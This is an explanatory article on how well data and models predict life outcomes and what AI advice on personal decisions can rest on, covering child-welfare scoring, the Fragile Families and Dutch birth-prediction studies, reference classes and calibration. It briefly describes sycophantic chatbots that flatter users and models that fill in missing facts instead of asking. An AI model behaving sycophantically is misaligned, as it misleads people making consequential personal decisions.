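# The limits of data when AI advises on life decisions

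## What would an AI need to know to advise someone on a life decision?

Artificial intelligence is used in life decisions in two ways. Courts, lenders, hospitals and child welfare agencies use predictive models, which learn from past records to estimate an outcome, such as illness or job loss, for a new person. An official then makes a decision about that person based partly on the estimate. People also ask chatbots about their own decisions, such as whether to take a job, leave a partner or have an operation. Chatbots are conversational systems built on large language models, which learn from text and answer in text.

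Predictive models and chatbots both rely on data about people, and both can go wrong because the data lack something the decision depends on. The missing information differs because the two get their data in quite different ways.

### An institution scores a person

Since 2016, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score from a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county may investigate a report or dismiss it, and the tool estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

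To build a model of this sort, developers collect past cases with known outcomes. Each case is a row containing facts about the family and a label, here whether a court ordered removal. A fitting procedure finds the weights that best predict the labels from the facts, and staff then apply those weights to new families whose outcomes are not yet known. The first version of the tool weighted more than 100 factors per child in a logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted factors and turns the sum into a probability) and converted the result to a score from 1 to 20, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle* lists birth, Medicaid, mental health, jail and probation records among the government files that supply the factors.

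The family neither asks the question nor supplies the data. The county chose the question in advance, and a judge's order is only a stand-in for the harm to children that the county worries about. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) found 47 applications in which machine learning predicts something about an individual's future and somebody acts on the prediction. For example, COMPAS predicts re-arrest or failure to appear in court to inform bail decisions, and a tool from the lender Upstart predicts repayment to inform loan decisions. It is hard to say how many more exist. California's agencies reported no high-risk systems in 2025 and six in 2026, and Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, writes that the state had failed to report some of those six in 2025.

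### A person asks a chatbot

A chatbot's developer trains a language model to predict a very large body of text, then trains it further to give answers that people find helpful. The text includes memoirs, forum threads and advice columns about people who went home to look after a parent, as well as pay scales and medical textbooks. The chatbot has no table of past cases and their outcomes. The text seldom includes a systematic follow-up of what happened to those people, and it omits anyone whose experience nobody wrote about.

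To advise someone on a life decision, an AI needs user context, meaning the facts about that person that affect what advice is good or safe for them. These facts have to come from the person, through their question, documents they upload, or earlier conversations if the product stores them. In research on financial advice summarised by MIT Sloan, language models advised people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even when those people had savings. The advice improved when the prompt included details such as retirement age, living costs and employment risk, which hardly anyone mentions unless asked.

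### An invented case

In a fictional example, a 41-year-old nurse with a permanent hospital post is weighing whether to resign and move to another city to care for her father, who is becoming frail. Her brother lives near him and has promised to help.

Some of what she would need to know is recorded, meaning that a file or database already holds it. Some is recordable, meaning that nobody has written it down but somebody could before she has to give notice. The rest is unknowable, because nobody could find it out in time.

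| What bears on her decision | Status | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Her salary, pension rights and notice period | Recorded | In her contract; a chatbot has them only if she supplies them |
| Nursing vacancies and rents in her father's city | Recorded | In public listings that soon go out of date |
| Her father's diagnosis | Recorded | In his medical file, which she may have no right to read |
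| How patients with that diagnosis usually fare | Recorded | In medical studies, for whichever patients took part |
| How much help he needs on an ordinary day | Recordable | She could keep a log for a few weeks |
| What he wants | Recordable | She can ask, though he may hide it to spare her |
| Whether the hospital would take her back | Recordable | She can ask for an answer in writing |
| What her brother promises | Recordable | He has said it once already |
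| Whether her brother keeps the promise | Unknowable | It depends on what he does after she has moved |
| How many years her father will need care | Unknowable | A probability is the most anyone can give her |
| How she will feel about full-time caring after two years | Unknowable | She has never done it |
| How life would have gone on the path she turns down | Unknowable | It stays unknowable afterwards |

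The four recorded items sit in four different places, and no system is likely to hold them all. The nurse also has a good deal of private information, meaning relevant facts that a human has and the model lacks, such as how her father sounded on the phone last week or how her brother behaved when their mother was ill. Professionals have private information too. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, drew on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers who disagreed with a score pointed, among other things, to the algorithm's lack of contextual knowledge.

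### Four gaps in the data

Data completeness is the extent to which the data include the people, facts and outcomes that a given decision depends on. A payroll file may be complete enough to calculate the nurse's pension but nearly useless for working out whether she should leave.

Representativeness is how closely the people in the data resemble those the advice is for, and it suffers when some kinds of people are missing. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fictional US state that drops its minimum driving age and licenses anyone whom a model rates as a low accident risk. The state trains the model on existing drivers, so the data include nobody under 16, the group that the new policy allows to apply. The nurse could have the same problem if studies of family carers followed mostly retired people, or people who had no secure job to lose.

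A probability for a new case comes from a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate it. If that group is the wrong one, the probability is no longer calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 70% probability no longer happen about 70% of the time. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions on detention before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. The tool's risk thresholds were badly off in those places, which led to too much detention.

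Data on thousands of similar people can still leave out relevant facts about the person seeking advice. If a model uses a nurse's age, occupation and postcode but not whether she has a brother nearby, it gives her the same estimate as a nurse of the same age and postcode without one. A chatbot has no fixed fields, so it could take the brother into account if she mentions him.

Data on outcomes are harder to get, because a decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* concludes more generally that training data often depend on earlier decisions, and that there is no guarantee of how a model will extrapolate to a group on which nobody collected data.

 

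The argument in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) concerns institutions, but it applies more strongly to an individual. The nurse will never observe her counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had she chosen the other option. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one has no effect on the weather. Other researchers have argued that many policy problems are like this, but Wang and colleagues reply that they came across none in which the best intervention could be found without a causal model. The nurse's move would change her income, her father's health and probably her brother's behaviour, so she needs one forecast for going and another for staying. The first Allegheny tool was somewhat similar, with one score for the risk of removal if the county investigated and another for the risk of a new report if it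 did not. The county kept only the removal score in the second version, partly because a check against children's medical visits for injuries suggested that the other score added nothing (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

Last, the data may contain unverifiable information, meaning statements that the system or the person advised cannot check when the decision is made. The brother's promise is one example for the nurse. For a chatbot, nearly everything she types is unverifiable, including her description of the brother.

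More data would solve only some of these problems. When people are missing from the data, more records help only if they are about those people; 1.5 million cases from elsewhere did not help the places with little violent crime. Missing facts require more detail about each person, which adding people does not provide. Studies can partly fill in unobserved outcomes. An agency could investigate a random sample of the reports it would normally dismiss, and a trial can compare groups who took different options. But these methods yield averages, and however many people take part, they cannot show what would have happened to the nurse had she chosen differently. More text does not make a statement verifiable. Ten paragraphs from the nurse about her brother are still one person's account, and checking it would take a second source.

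When information is missing, an AI system can still produce an answer, and usually will. It could instead abstain, which means declining to give a recommendation because the available information does not support one. Institutions and developers also rely on human oversight, a person's power to understand, check, override or ignore the system's recommendation. How much protection this gives is uncertain, since *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that about three quarters of participants reported following a chatbot's advice.

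### How often people hand the decision over

People already ask chatbots about life decisions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a large sample of conversations involved personal guidance. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week and 12% never did, though this was a group of heavy users. Respondents quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) mentioned a job offer, a major surgery, and whether to improve the house or pay down the mortgage.

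*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) offers a typology of the different things people ask for when they seek advice from a language model. In the paper's terms, people use a model as an oracle when they treat it as an authority on a subjective personal question and leave the judgment to it. The typology covers four tasks, each with an oracle role and a counterpart that leaves the judgment with the user. The nurse might ask what her father's silence on the phone means (the model as interpreter) or ask for several possible readings of it. She might ask whether staying would be selfish (evaluator) or what considerations people weigh in such cases. If she asks "Should I resign?", the model is a decision-maker, but if she asks for options and their likely consequences, it is a strategist. She might have it write the resignation letter from scratch (ghost-writer) or tidy a draft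 of her own.

Cheng and colleagues then used another language model to sort real messages into these roles. Two human annotators agreed with its labels well above chance on a sample of 219. The public data included 60,376 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026. Another 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026, came from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories.

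Personal questions made up 18% of the public prompts in WildChat and 38% in ThoughtTrace. Among these, more than 90% of requests to interpret or judge something took the oracle form, in which the user asks the model to decide. About 45% of requests about choosing an action did the same.

In the donated histories, the oracle share rose steadily over the period, with a correlation of 0.80 between share and time. This measures how regular the rise was and indicates little about its size. The decision-maker and interpreter roles both grew, while the strategist role shrank. WildChat showed the same trend for interpreting and evaluating, but only the rise in interpreting remained significant when the researchers compared each role with all prompts, personal or not. WildChat stops in May 2024 and ThoughtTrace is a single snapshot, so the evidence for a trend continuing into 2026 comes from the 52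 donors. They were recruited as regular users of chatbots for personal matters, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in how people ask from changes in the models and in who uses them. The evidence for a rise is therefore decent, but it does not support an estimate for the whole population.

Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent role, and decision-maker, which they ranked fourth, came first in their data. This can limit the context users give, because a person who types only "should I resign?" without noticing that she is delegating the choice has little reason to add the facts it depends on. The model may not ask for them either. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill in what is missing.

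Part of the pattern seems to come from how people regard AI. In an experiment with 520 participants, those who discussed a pending decision with an AI made oracle requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who believed they were talking to another participant. The supposed participant was a language model posing as a human, so its style of reply may explain some of the difference.

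The chatbot's behaviour also contributes to oracle requests. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that was sycophantic (tending to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant), contradicting or balanced. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages with the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% with the contradicting one and 4.4% with the balanced one. With the sycophantic chatbot, the share also grew significantly over the three weeks, mostly because people increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others.

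## How well can life outcomes be predicted when the data are rich?

Government agencies keep files for administrative purposes, so a model trained on them may predict badly simply because the files contain too little information. Social scientists have better data, including studies that have followed the same people for decades and asked them about health, money, family and school. Several research groups have trained predictive models on the answers. The models did best on things that tend to persist, such as body weight and household income. For most other outcomes, they did little better than guessing the average.

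### Two ways to score a prediction

R² compares a model with a very lazy forecast, which is to predict the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the squared errors from predicting the average)

Suppose four teenagers have grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Their mean is 3.0, and guessing 3.0 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which total 2.5. A model that predicts 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5 has squared errors totaling 0.5, so its R² is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8. A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0, which can happen when researchers test a model on new people.

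Even a low R² overstates how much a model reduces the typical error, because R² is based on squared errors. If guessing the average is typically off by 1 point on a teenager's grades, a model with an R² of 0.19 is typically off by 0.9, and one with an R² of 0.03 by about 0.985.

F1 suits yes-or-no events that happen to a minority. Suppose 20 people out of 100 will have a child in the next three years. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is right 80% of the time but identifies none of the 20. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "yes" predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of people who have a child that the model identifies. If another model predicts "yes" for 25 people and 15 of them have a child, its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. Its F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

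F1 also depends on how common the event is. Flagging all 100 people would score 0.33 in this example, and less if births were rarer.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, and recruited extra unmarried mothers. It collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15 from parents, teachers and carers, and later from the children. In the Fragile Families Challenge, named after the study's old title, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave hundreds of researchers the data up to age 9 and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the main carer had been laid off. They published the results in 2020.

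To predict grades, the entrants had 12,942 features (recorded facts about a child or family) and the outcomes of 2,121 families. The organisers scored the entries on other families. The best R² for grades was 0.19, according to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), and scores for the other five outcomes were also low. The best entries did only modestly better than a subject expert's linear regression with four variables.

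### 484 outcomes instead of six

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. To find out, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, including Salganik, returned to the same study for *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026). They used more than 15,000 features from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes recorded at age 15, ranging from household income and honours classes to how often the teenager ate breakfast and whether they seemed nervous to the interviewer.

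For each outcome, Cantrell and colleagues used an automatic procedure that combined 17 kinds of model, from penalised regression to neural networks, with ten ways of selecting the most informative features and two ways of rescaling them. With different settings for each model, it trained as many as 15,160 models per outcome. They divided the families into five parts, chose the best combination using four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for scoring. Because they scored each combination on families not used to choose it, luck in the selection did not inflate the final score.

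The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winning model with a regression on the single feature most strongly related to the outcome. The winning models' median gain in R² was 0.01, and only 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35. The single-feature regression did better for 31% of outcomes, which they attribute to the difficulty of picking the best model from limited data.

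| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² from one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Main carer has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor has diagnosed asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Height is only an apparent exception. The complex model scored nearly twice as high as the simple one, but the simple model's only feature was the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added one more feature by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9, the two-feature model also reached 0.62.

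Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, against 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. Adults' lives may be more settled, but other differences between the two sets of questions could also explain the gap. Scales that averaged several answers were easier to predict than single answers (0.06 against 0.02), probably because noise in the answers partly cancels out. Few people need advice about the most predictable outcomes. A teenager's height does not depend on a choice, and a family can usually guess its own income better than a model can.

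These figures come from half the sample, 2,121 families. Cantrell and colleagues plan to run the procedure on the other half after peer review, so the numbers may change a little. An automatic procedure might do worse than a specialist who works on one outcome for months, but this one performed about as well as the Challenge's winners on the five outcomes that both studies covered.

The six-year gap between the last features and the outcomes is a bigger obstacle to generalising. Agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier, and they usually have data on many more people, though fewer facts about each. But the test was easier in another respect, because all the children belonged to one cohort, whereas an agency has to apply its model to people who come later, when the old patterns may no longer hold.

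*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites other studies in which models using a single variable, or only information about a person's neighbourhood or district, were competitive with much more complex models.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A few thousand families is a small sample for 15,000 features. The Netherlands allows a test without that limit because its government registers cover the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a data challenge in which 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

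The teams worked with two sources, registers and a survey. The registers went back to the mid-1990s and covered jobs, income, wealth, education, addresses and partners, and links between relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. They did not include medical records. Teams trained their models on data from about 4 million people, and the organisers scored the models on about 1 million others. The survey had asked members of a panel about many of the same topics, as well as their health, values, relationships and plans for children. It had more than 30,000 variables but known outcomes for only 1,382 people, 395 of whom made up the test group.

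| Prediction based on | Test group | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | Register | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Best register model | Register | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| The same demographic facts | Survey | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Stated intentions about children only | Survey | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Best survey model | Survey | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The best register model flagged 64% of the people who went on to have a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. The best survey model flagged a similar share (66%), but 91% of the people it flagged had a child.

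Sivak and colleagues note that the best F1 was three times that of the demographic baseline in both groups. This comparison slightly overstates the models' advantage, because the baseline flagged only people whose estimated probability was above one half, while several teams adjusted their cut-off to raise F1. In the register group, where 15% had a child, flagging everyone would have given an F1 of about 0.26, higher than the baseline's. R², which needs no cut-off, still improved a good deal for the register models, from 0.15 to 0.35.

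Births are therefore far more predictable than the typical outcome in the American study. The time horizon was half as long, and many people who will have a child within three years are already planning to.

### Asking people what they intend

The intentions baseline used two survey questions, which asked whether people thought they would have more children and, if so, within how many years. Only 38% of the 69 survey entries beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed every question about intentions from the best survey model and retrained it, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The F1 of another model, which used all the variables from 2017 to 2020, fell from 0.71 to 0.54, even though thousands of other answers remained.

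Those two questions also scored higher than 25 years of records on millions of people, with an F1 of 0.64 against 0.59. The comparison is not quite fair, because one possible answer was that the respondent or their partner was already pregnant. Births were also more common in the survey group, at 22% against 15%, which raises F1.

The organisers linked the survey to the registers and tested the best survey model and the best register model on the same people. The survey model's average squared error was 0.09 and the register model's was 0.12, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. When they retrained the survey model and adjusted its test group to match the register's birth rate, its F1 was 0.63, still above 0.59, but with a margin of error from 0.56 to 0.69. The survey model may also have had an advantage from training on members of the same panel. Survey answers from fewer than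 2,000 people therefore predicted at least as well as the registers, and probably somewhat better, and the answers about intentions mattered most. Nobody tested the two intention questions alone against the registers on the same people.

Register data improved the survey model's predictions. Its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 when the organisers gave it the register model's probability for each person as an extra feature. The gain appeared only when the register model had trained on the full 4 million people. Versions trained on 500,000 people, with only the features that the survey also had, did not help.

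Intentions probably predict births so well because they reflect many things that registers don't record, such as how a couple gets on or what they think a child would cost them. But they are far from perfect predictors. People who hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one within three years than people who hoped for one within a year or two.

This helps with advice in one way, since a chatbot can ask people what they intend. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to have a child has probably not settled on an intention yet, so the most useful fact for predicting what they will do is missing.

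### How much of the error is luck?

Even with perfect data, nobody could predict every birth, because conception and pregnancy involve chance. Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this chance limits prediction. They created artificial people with the ages, partnerships and intentions of real survey respondents. Those who had a partner and wanted a child tried to conceive every month, and the simulation used known rates for each age to decide at random whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Some couples who wanted no child had one by accident. The researchers then fitted a model to predict these artificial people's births from their age, partnership and intention. Only these factors and chance affected the outcomes, so the model's remaining errors were due to chance.

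The model's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending on the assumed share of births that result from failed contraception. The lower figures are for a share of 17%, which includes all unplanned Dutch births, and the higher ones are for 1%.

The best survey model scores 0.76, well below that ceiling. To reach it, the model would have to identify between 83% and 99% of the people who have a child, up from 66%, without adding false alarms.

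The true ceiling on predictability is probably lower than the simulated one, because nobody in the simulation changes their mind, splits up or postpones having a child after losing a job. It could also be higher, since genetic or medical data might predict part of what the simulation treats as luck.

Training on more people would not close much of the gap. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes and found little improvement beyond about 100,000 people. The survey model's gains flattened at around 1,000. But the survey curve stops at 1,688 people, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on a survey of 100,000 would predict.

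Some people were hard to predict by any method. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. The best one also missed more of the births that came later in the three years, and the share it predicted correctly fell fastest in the first months.

### Why the errors remain

Lundberg and colleagues went back to families in the American study to find out why the models had failed. They start from a standard result in statistics, which splits a model's average squared error into two parts:

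prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction for those people and their true average outcome.

Suppose ten children have identical records, and five end up with a grade average of 2.0 and five with 4.0. The best possible prediction for all ten is 3.0. It is off by one point for each child, so the irreducible error is 1.0. If a model predicts 3.2 instead, the average squared error rises to 1.04, and the extra 0.04 is learning error.

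"Irreducible" is slightly misleading because the error is irreducible only for a given set of features. Records on another thousand children would leave the error at 1.0, but a new fact that distinguished the five weak students from the five strong ones would remove it.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 families, all from the group that the Challenge had held out for testing. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the Challenge's best model had predicted. The main interviewer in each case knew neither the prediction nor the result. The team found three sources of irreducible error in these interviews.

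- Events after the last data collection. Bella (all the names are pseudonyms) had married parents in steady jobs and a happy childhood. Then her father died, and she eventually dropped out of high school. Charles went to an online school, and in the term when the study recorded his grades he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted 3.15 and he got 1.75.
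- Facts that nobody recorded. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better one. She got 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04.
- Facts recorded too coarsely. At age 9, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest option, for her relationship with her mother. That put her in the same category as children with much milder problems. Her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

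These accounts are persuasive, but the families already knew how things had turned out when they told their stories. A model that had known about Lola's neighbour might still have predicted 3.04, since other children with kind neighbours may have done badly. The interviews also didn't produce a short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions. Something that mattered in one family, such as a landlord who built a gym in the basement for a boy who loved fitness, would rarely come up in another.

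Learning error arises when a model has too few cases to learn the average outcome for each combination of features. Even if each of the 12,942 features could take only two values, there would be far more possible combinations than atoms in the universe, so no data set could show the average outcome for each. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still have to estimate about 500,000 quantities from 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues therefore warn that recording more facts about each person lowers irreducible error but can raise learning error if the number of people does not grow enough as well.

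The Dutch results fit this account. Adding people stopped improving the predictions long before the full 4 million, so a lack of people was probably not the main problem. Much of the remaining error came from information the registers do not record, some of which was supplied by questions about intentions. The American study had a small sample, so learning error could be a larger share of its total error, and the median R² of 0.03 may understate how well the same questions could predict outcomes if many more families had answered them.

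### Would newer methods do better?

Most of the entries in these studies used fairly standard methods. Gradient-boosted decision trees won both parts of the Dutch challenge. These models add up the predictions of many small sets of yes-or-no rules and have been popular for years. Newer methods, especially those behind chatbots, might find patterns that these miss.

The Dutch challenge included two attempts to do so. One team followed the approach of life2vec, a model that Savcisens and colleagues described in 2024. Life2vec treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job or a move, and learns how events tend to follow one another, much as a language model does with words. The team trained a model of this kind from scratch on about 19 million life sequences and then tuned it to predict births. Its F1 was 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the winning decision trees. This tested the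 approach on one outcome, and life2vec itself may do better or worse on others.

Another team turned each person's records into a short biography in plain language and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on these biographies. It also scored 0.57. However, each biography included the probability from a decision-tree model, and the team says the score was mainly due to this probability. Without it, the language model did worse in the team's own tests.

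That is weak evidence about what a language model could do today. The team had limited computing time on a secure system in 2024, so it kept each biography to about three pages, with details of the person's ten most recent addresses. The model was also small by current standards, and a much stronger one, given the whole record, might improve on 0.59.

*LifeSentence* (2026) reports the more optimistic result that a language model fine-tuned on life histories can make "competitive" predictions from a sample the size of an ordinary panel survey. The explanation is that the model has already learned from text how education, jobs and health tend to be related, so it needs data on fewer people to learn the rest. If this holds up, it would reduce learning error, which would matter most for studies like the American one. The paper also warns that the model brings in social biases from the text.

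Tabular foundation models are another candidate. They are trained in advance on many different tables of data and can then be applied to a new one with little preparation. Cantrell and colleagues think that one of them, TabPFN, might improve on their results, but they have not tried it and call the matter an open question.

Better methods seem more likely to bring a modest improvement than a large one. Very different methods scored between 0.57 and 0.59 on the Dutch registers, and combining the best models did not help. Better methods can make fuller use of the facts in a data set, and those facts sometimes hint at later events. But a record that stops at age 9 gives any method little information about a death at 12 or a school desk in the basement.

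None of this shows that a caseworker, doctor or friend would predict better. Lundberg and colleagues' decomposition applies to any forecast from a given set of facts, whether a person or a program makes it. Someone who reads the same file has the same irreducible error and some learning error of their own. People who know more than the file contains have an advantage, but they may not use it well. Charles's mother, for example, lived in the same house but realised what was happening in the basement only after the bad term.

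## What does a probability say about one person?

When a model gives a Dutch woman a 40% chance of having a child within three years, the figure comes from what happened to other people with similar records. She will either have a child or not, so nobody can check the 40% against her life. Researchers can only check how many people in a group had a child. She belongs to many groups, and the percentage can depend heavily on which one they use.

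### Several correct figures for one nurse

Suppose the nurse who may resign to care for her father wants to know how likely she is to find work within six months of moving. In invented records, 70% of nurses who move find work in that time, compared with 50% of people her age who move and 35% of recent arrivals in her father's city. All three figures are accurate, and she would belong to all three groups. Only three people in the records match her in occupation, age and city.

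If two of those three found work, her chance would seem to be 67%. If one of the two had been less lucky, it would seem to be 33%. Even if half of such people found work in the long run, either all or none of a group of three would find work a quarter of the time.

One standard shortcut combines the three larger groups instead, by multiplying their odds and adjusting for the rate among everyone who moves. It gives the nurse a 56% chance if that overall rate is 50%, but 36% if it is 60%. It also assumes that occupation, age and city are unrelated, both among people who found work and among those who didn't. That would be wrong if, for example, this city's hospitals were short of experienced nurses in particular.

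The logician John Venn described this difficulty, now called the reference class problem, in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). A person has any number of characteristics and so belongs to any number of classes, each with its own rate. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule favours nurses of her age over nurses in general. But it doesn't settle whether to use nurses of her age or nurses new to the city, since neither group contains the other. People can also reasonably disagree about how many cases make a statistic reliable.

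Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem arises in important versions of every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. In his view, part of the problem disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional, so that the nurse has one chance of work given her occupation and another given her age. But she still has to know which of them to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling the number a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts about the world should constrain that belief.

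*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. You could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, but they will usually differ because each ignores information that the other uses. Combining them is possible in principle but takes advanced mathematics. The nurse has a similar choice between how quickly she found work in the past and how quickly other nurses do.

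Adding more facts does not lead to a final answer either. Dawid considers the risk that Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer could look at people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. Each further fact leaves fewer matching people, until only Sam remains. Dawid sees little evidence that the death rate settles at a stable value before then, though such a value would be a natural candidate for Sam's true risk.

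Even a casino's odds depend on what the gambler knows. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) mentions a device that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built to predict roulette and used successfully in casinos in the 1960s. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, meaning a choice of which facts to look at and how to turn them into a number. On this account there is no correct reference class to discover, and Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem. That seems right about what a probability is, but the nurse still has to choose a method, and her choice may determine whether she goes.

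People often take a group's rate to be their own risk. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

### Calibrated models that disagree

Calibration is useful, and developers often cite it to defend a model's probabilities, but many different models can be calibrated at once. Suppose 500 of 1,000 nurses who moved found work within six months, and three models made forecasts for all of them.

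| Model | Fact it uses | Forecasts | Nurses who found work | Forecast for our nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 50% for all 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| B | Family in the new city | 70% for the 500 with family there, 30% for the other 500 | 350 and 150 | 70% |
| C | Age | 35% for the 500 aged over 40, 65% for the other 500 | 175 and 325 | 35% |

All three are perfectly calibrated. Dawid makes the same point with weather. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who gets every day right.

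Other measures can rank the models. Average squared error over all 1,000 nurses is lowest for B, at 0.21, compared with 0.23 for C and 0.25 for A. But this does not make 70% the best figure for a nurse who has family in the city and is over 40. Suppose 250 nurses fit both descriptions and 140 found work. Their rate is 56%, which differs from all three models' estimates.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the claim that a score calibrated within each group means the same thing for everyone who receives it. It argues that a score has a definite meaning for one person only if we know the right reference class for that person. If we knew that, we could look up the rate in that class and would not need calibration to tell us what the score means.

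Dawid also considers a much stricter test, in which the forecasts have to match the outcomes in every subset of cases that anyone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. He shows that if two forecasters with the same information both pass, their forecasts become practically identical in the long run. This is the closest anyone comes to recovering one correct number from group data. But the result holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the figures for a few people and still pass. Dawid adds that no forecasting system can be guaranteed to pass whatever happens. The numbers are also correct only relative to the information used.

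### How often good models disagree

The models in the table are invented, but researchers have measured how much real models differ. When models that are about equally accurate give the same person different predictions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, trained simple yes-or-no classifiers on eight datasets and, for each, looked for competing models whose accuracy was within 1% of a baseline model's. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people received a different prediction from at least one competing model than from the baseline. In data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest, the figure was 44%, and a single competing model could differ from the baseline on 17% of people.

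In data on violent reoffending, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. An analyst who trained only one model would not see this.

A tiny change in the underlying probability can flip a yes-or-no answer, so these figures may exaggerate how far apart the models were. But models can also give the same answer when their probabilities are far apart. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two models return the same yes-or-no answer for everybody, yet one puts a particular person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%, a difference that would probably matter to a patient.

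The 2019 percentages come from simple models on a handful of datasets, so they are a poor guide to how often today's systems would disagree. The problem is probably worse where outcomes are hard to predict, as most life outcomes are, because many different models can then have about the same mediocre accuracy.

### Bringing two models into agreement

Disagreement between models can reveal their errors. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) observe in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two models give clearly different forecasts for a large group, they cannot both be right about that group on average. Data on the group will therefore show that at least one model is wrong, and by how much.

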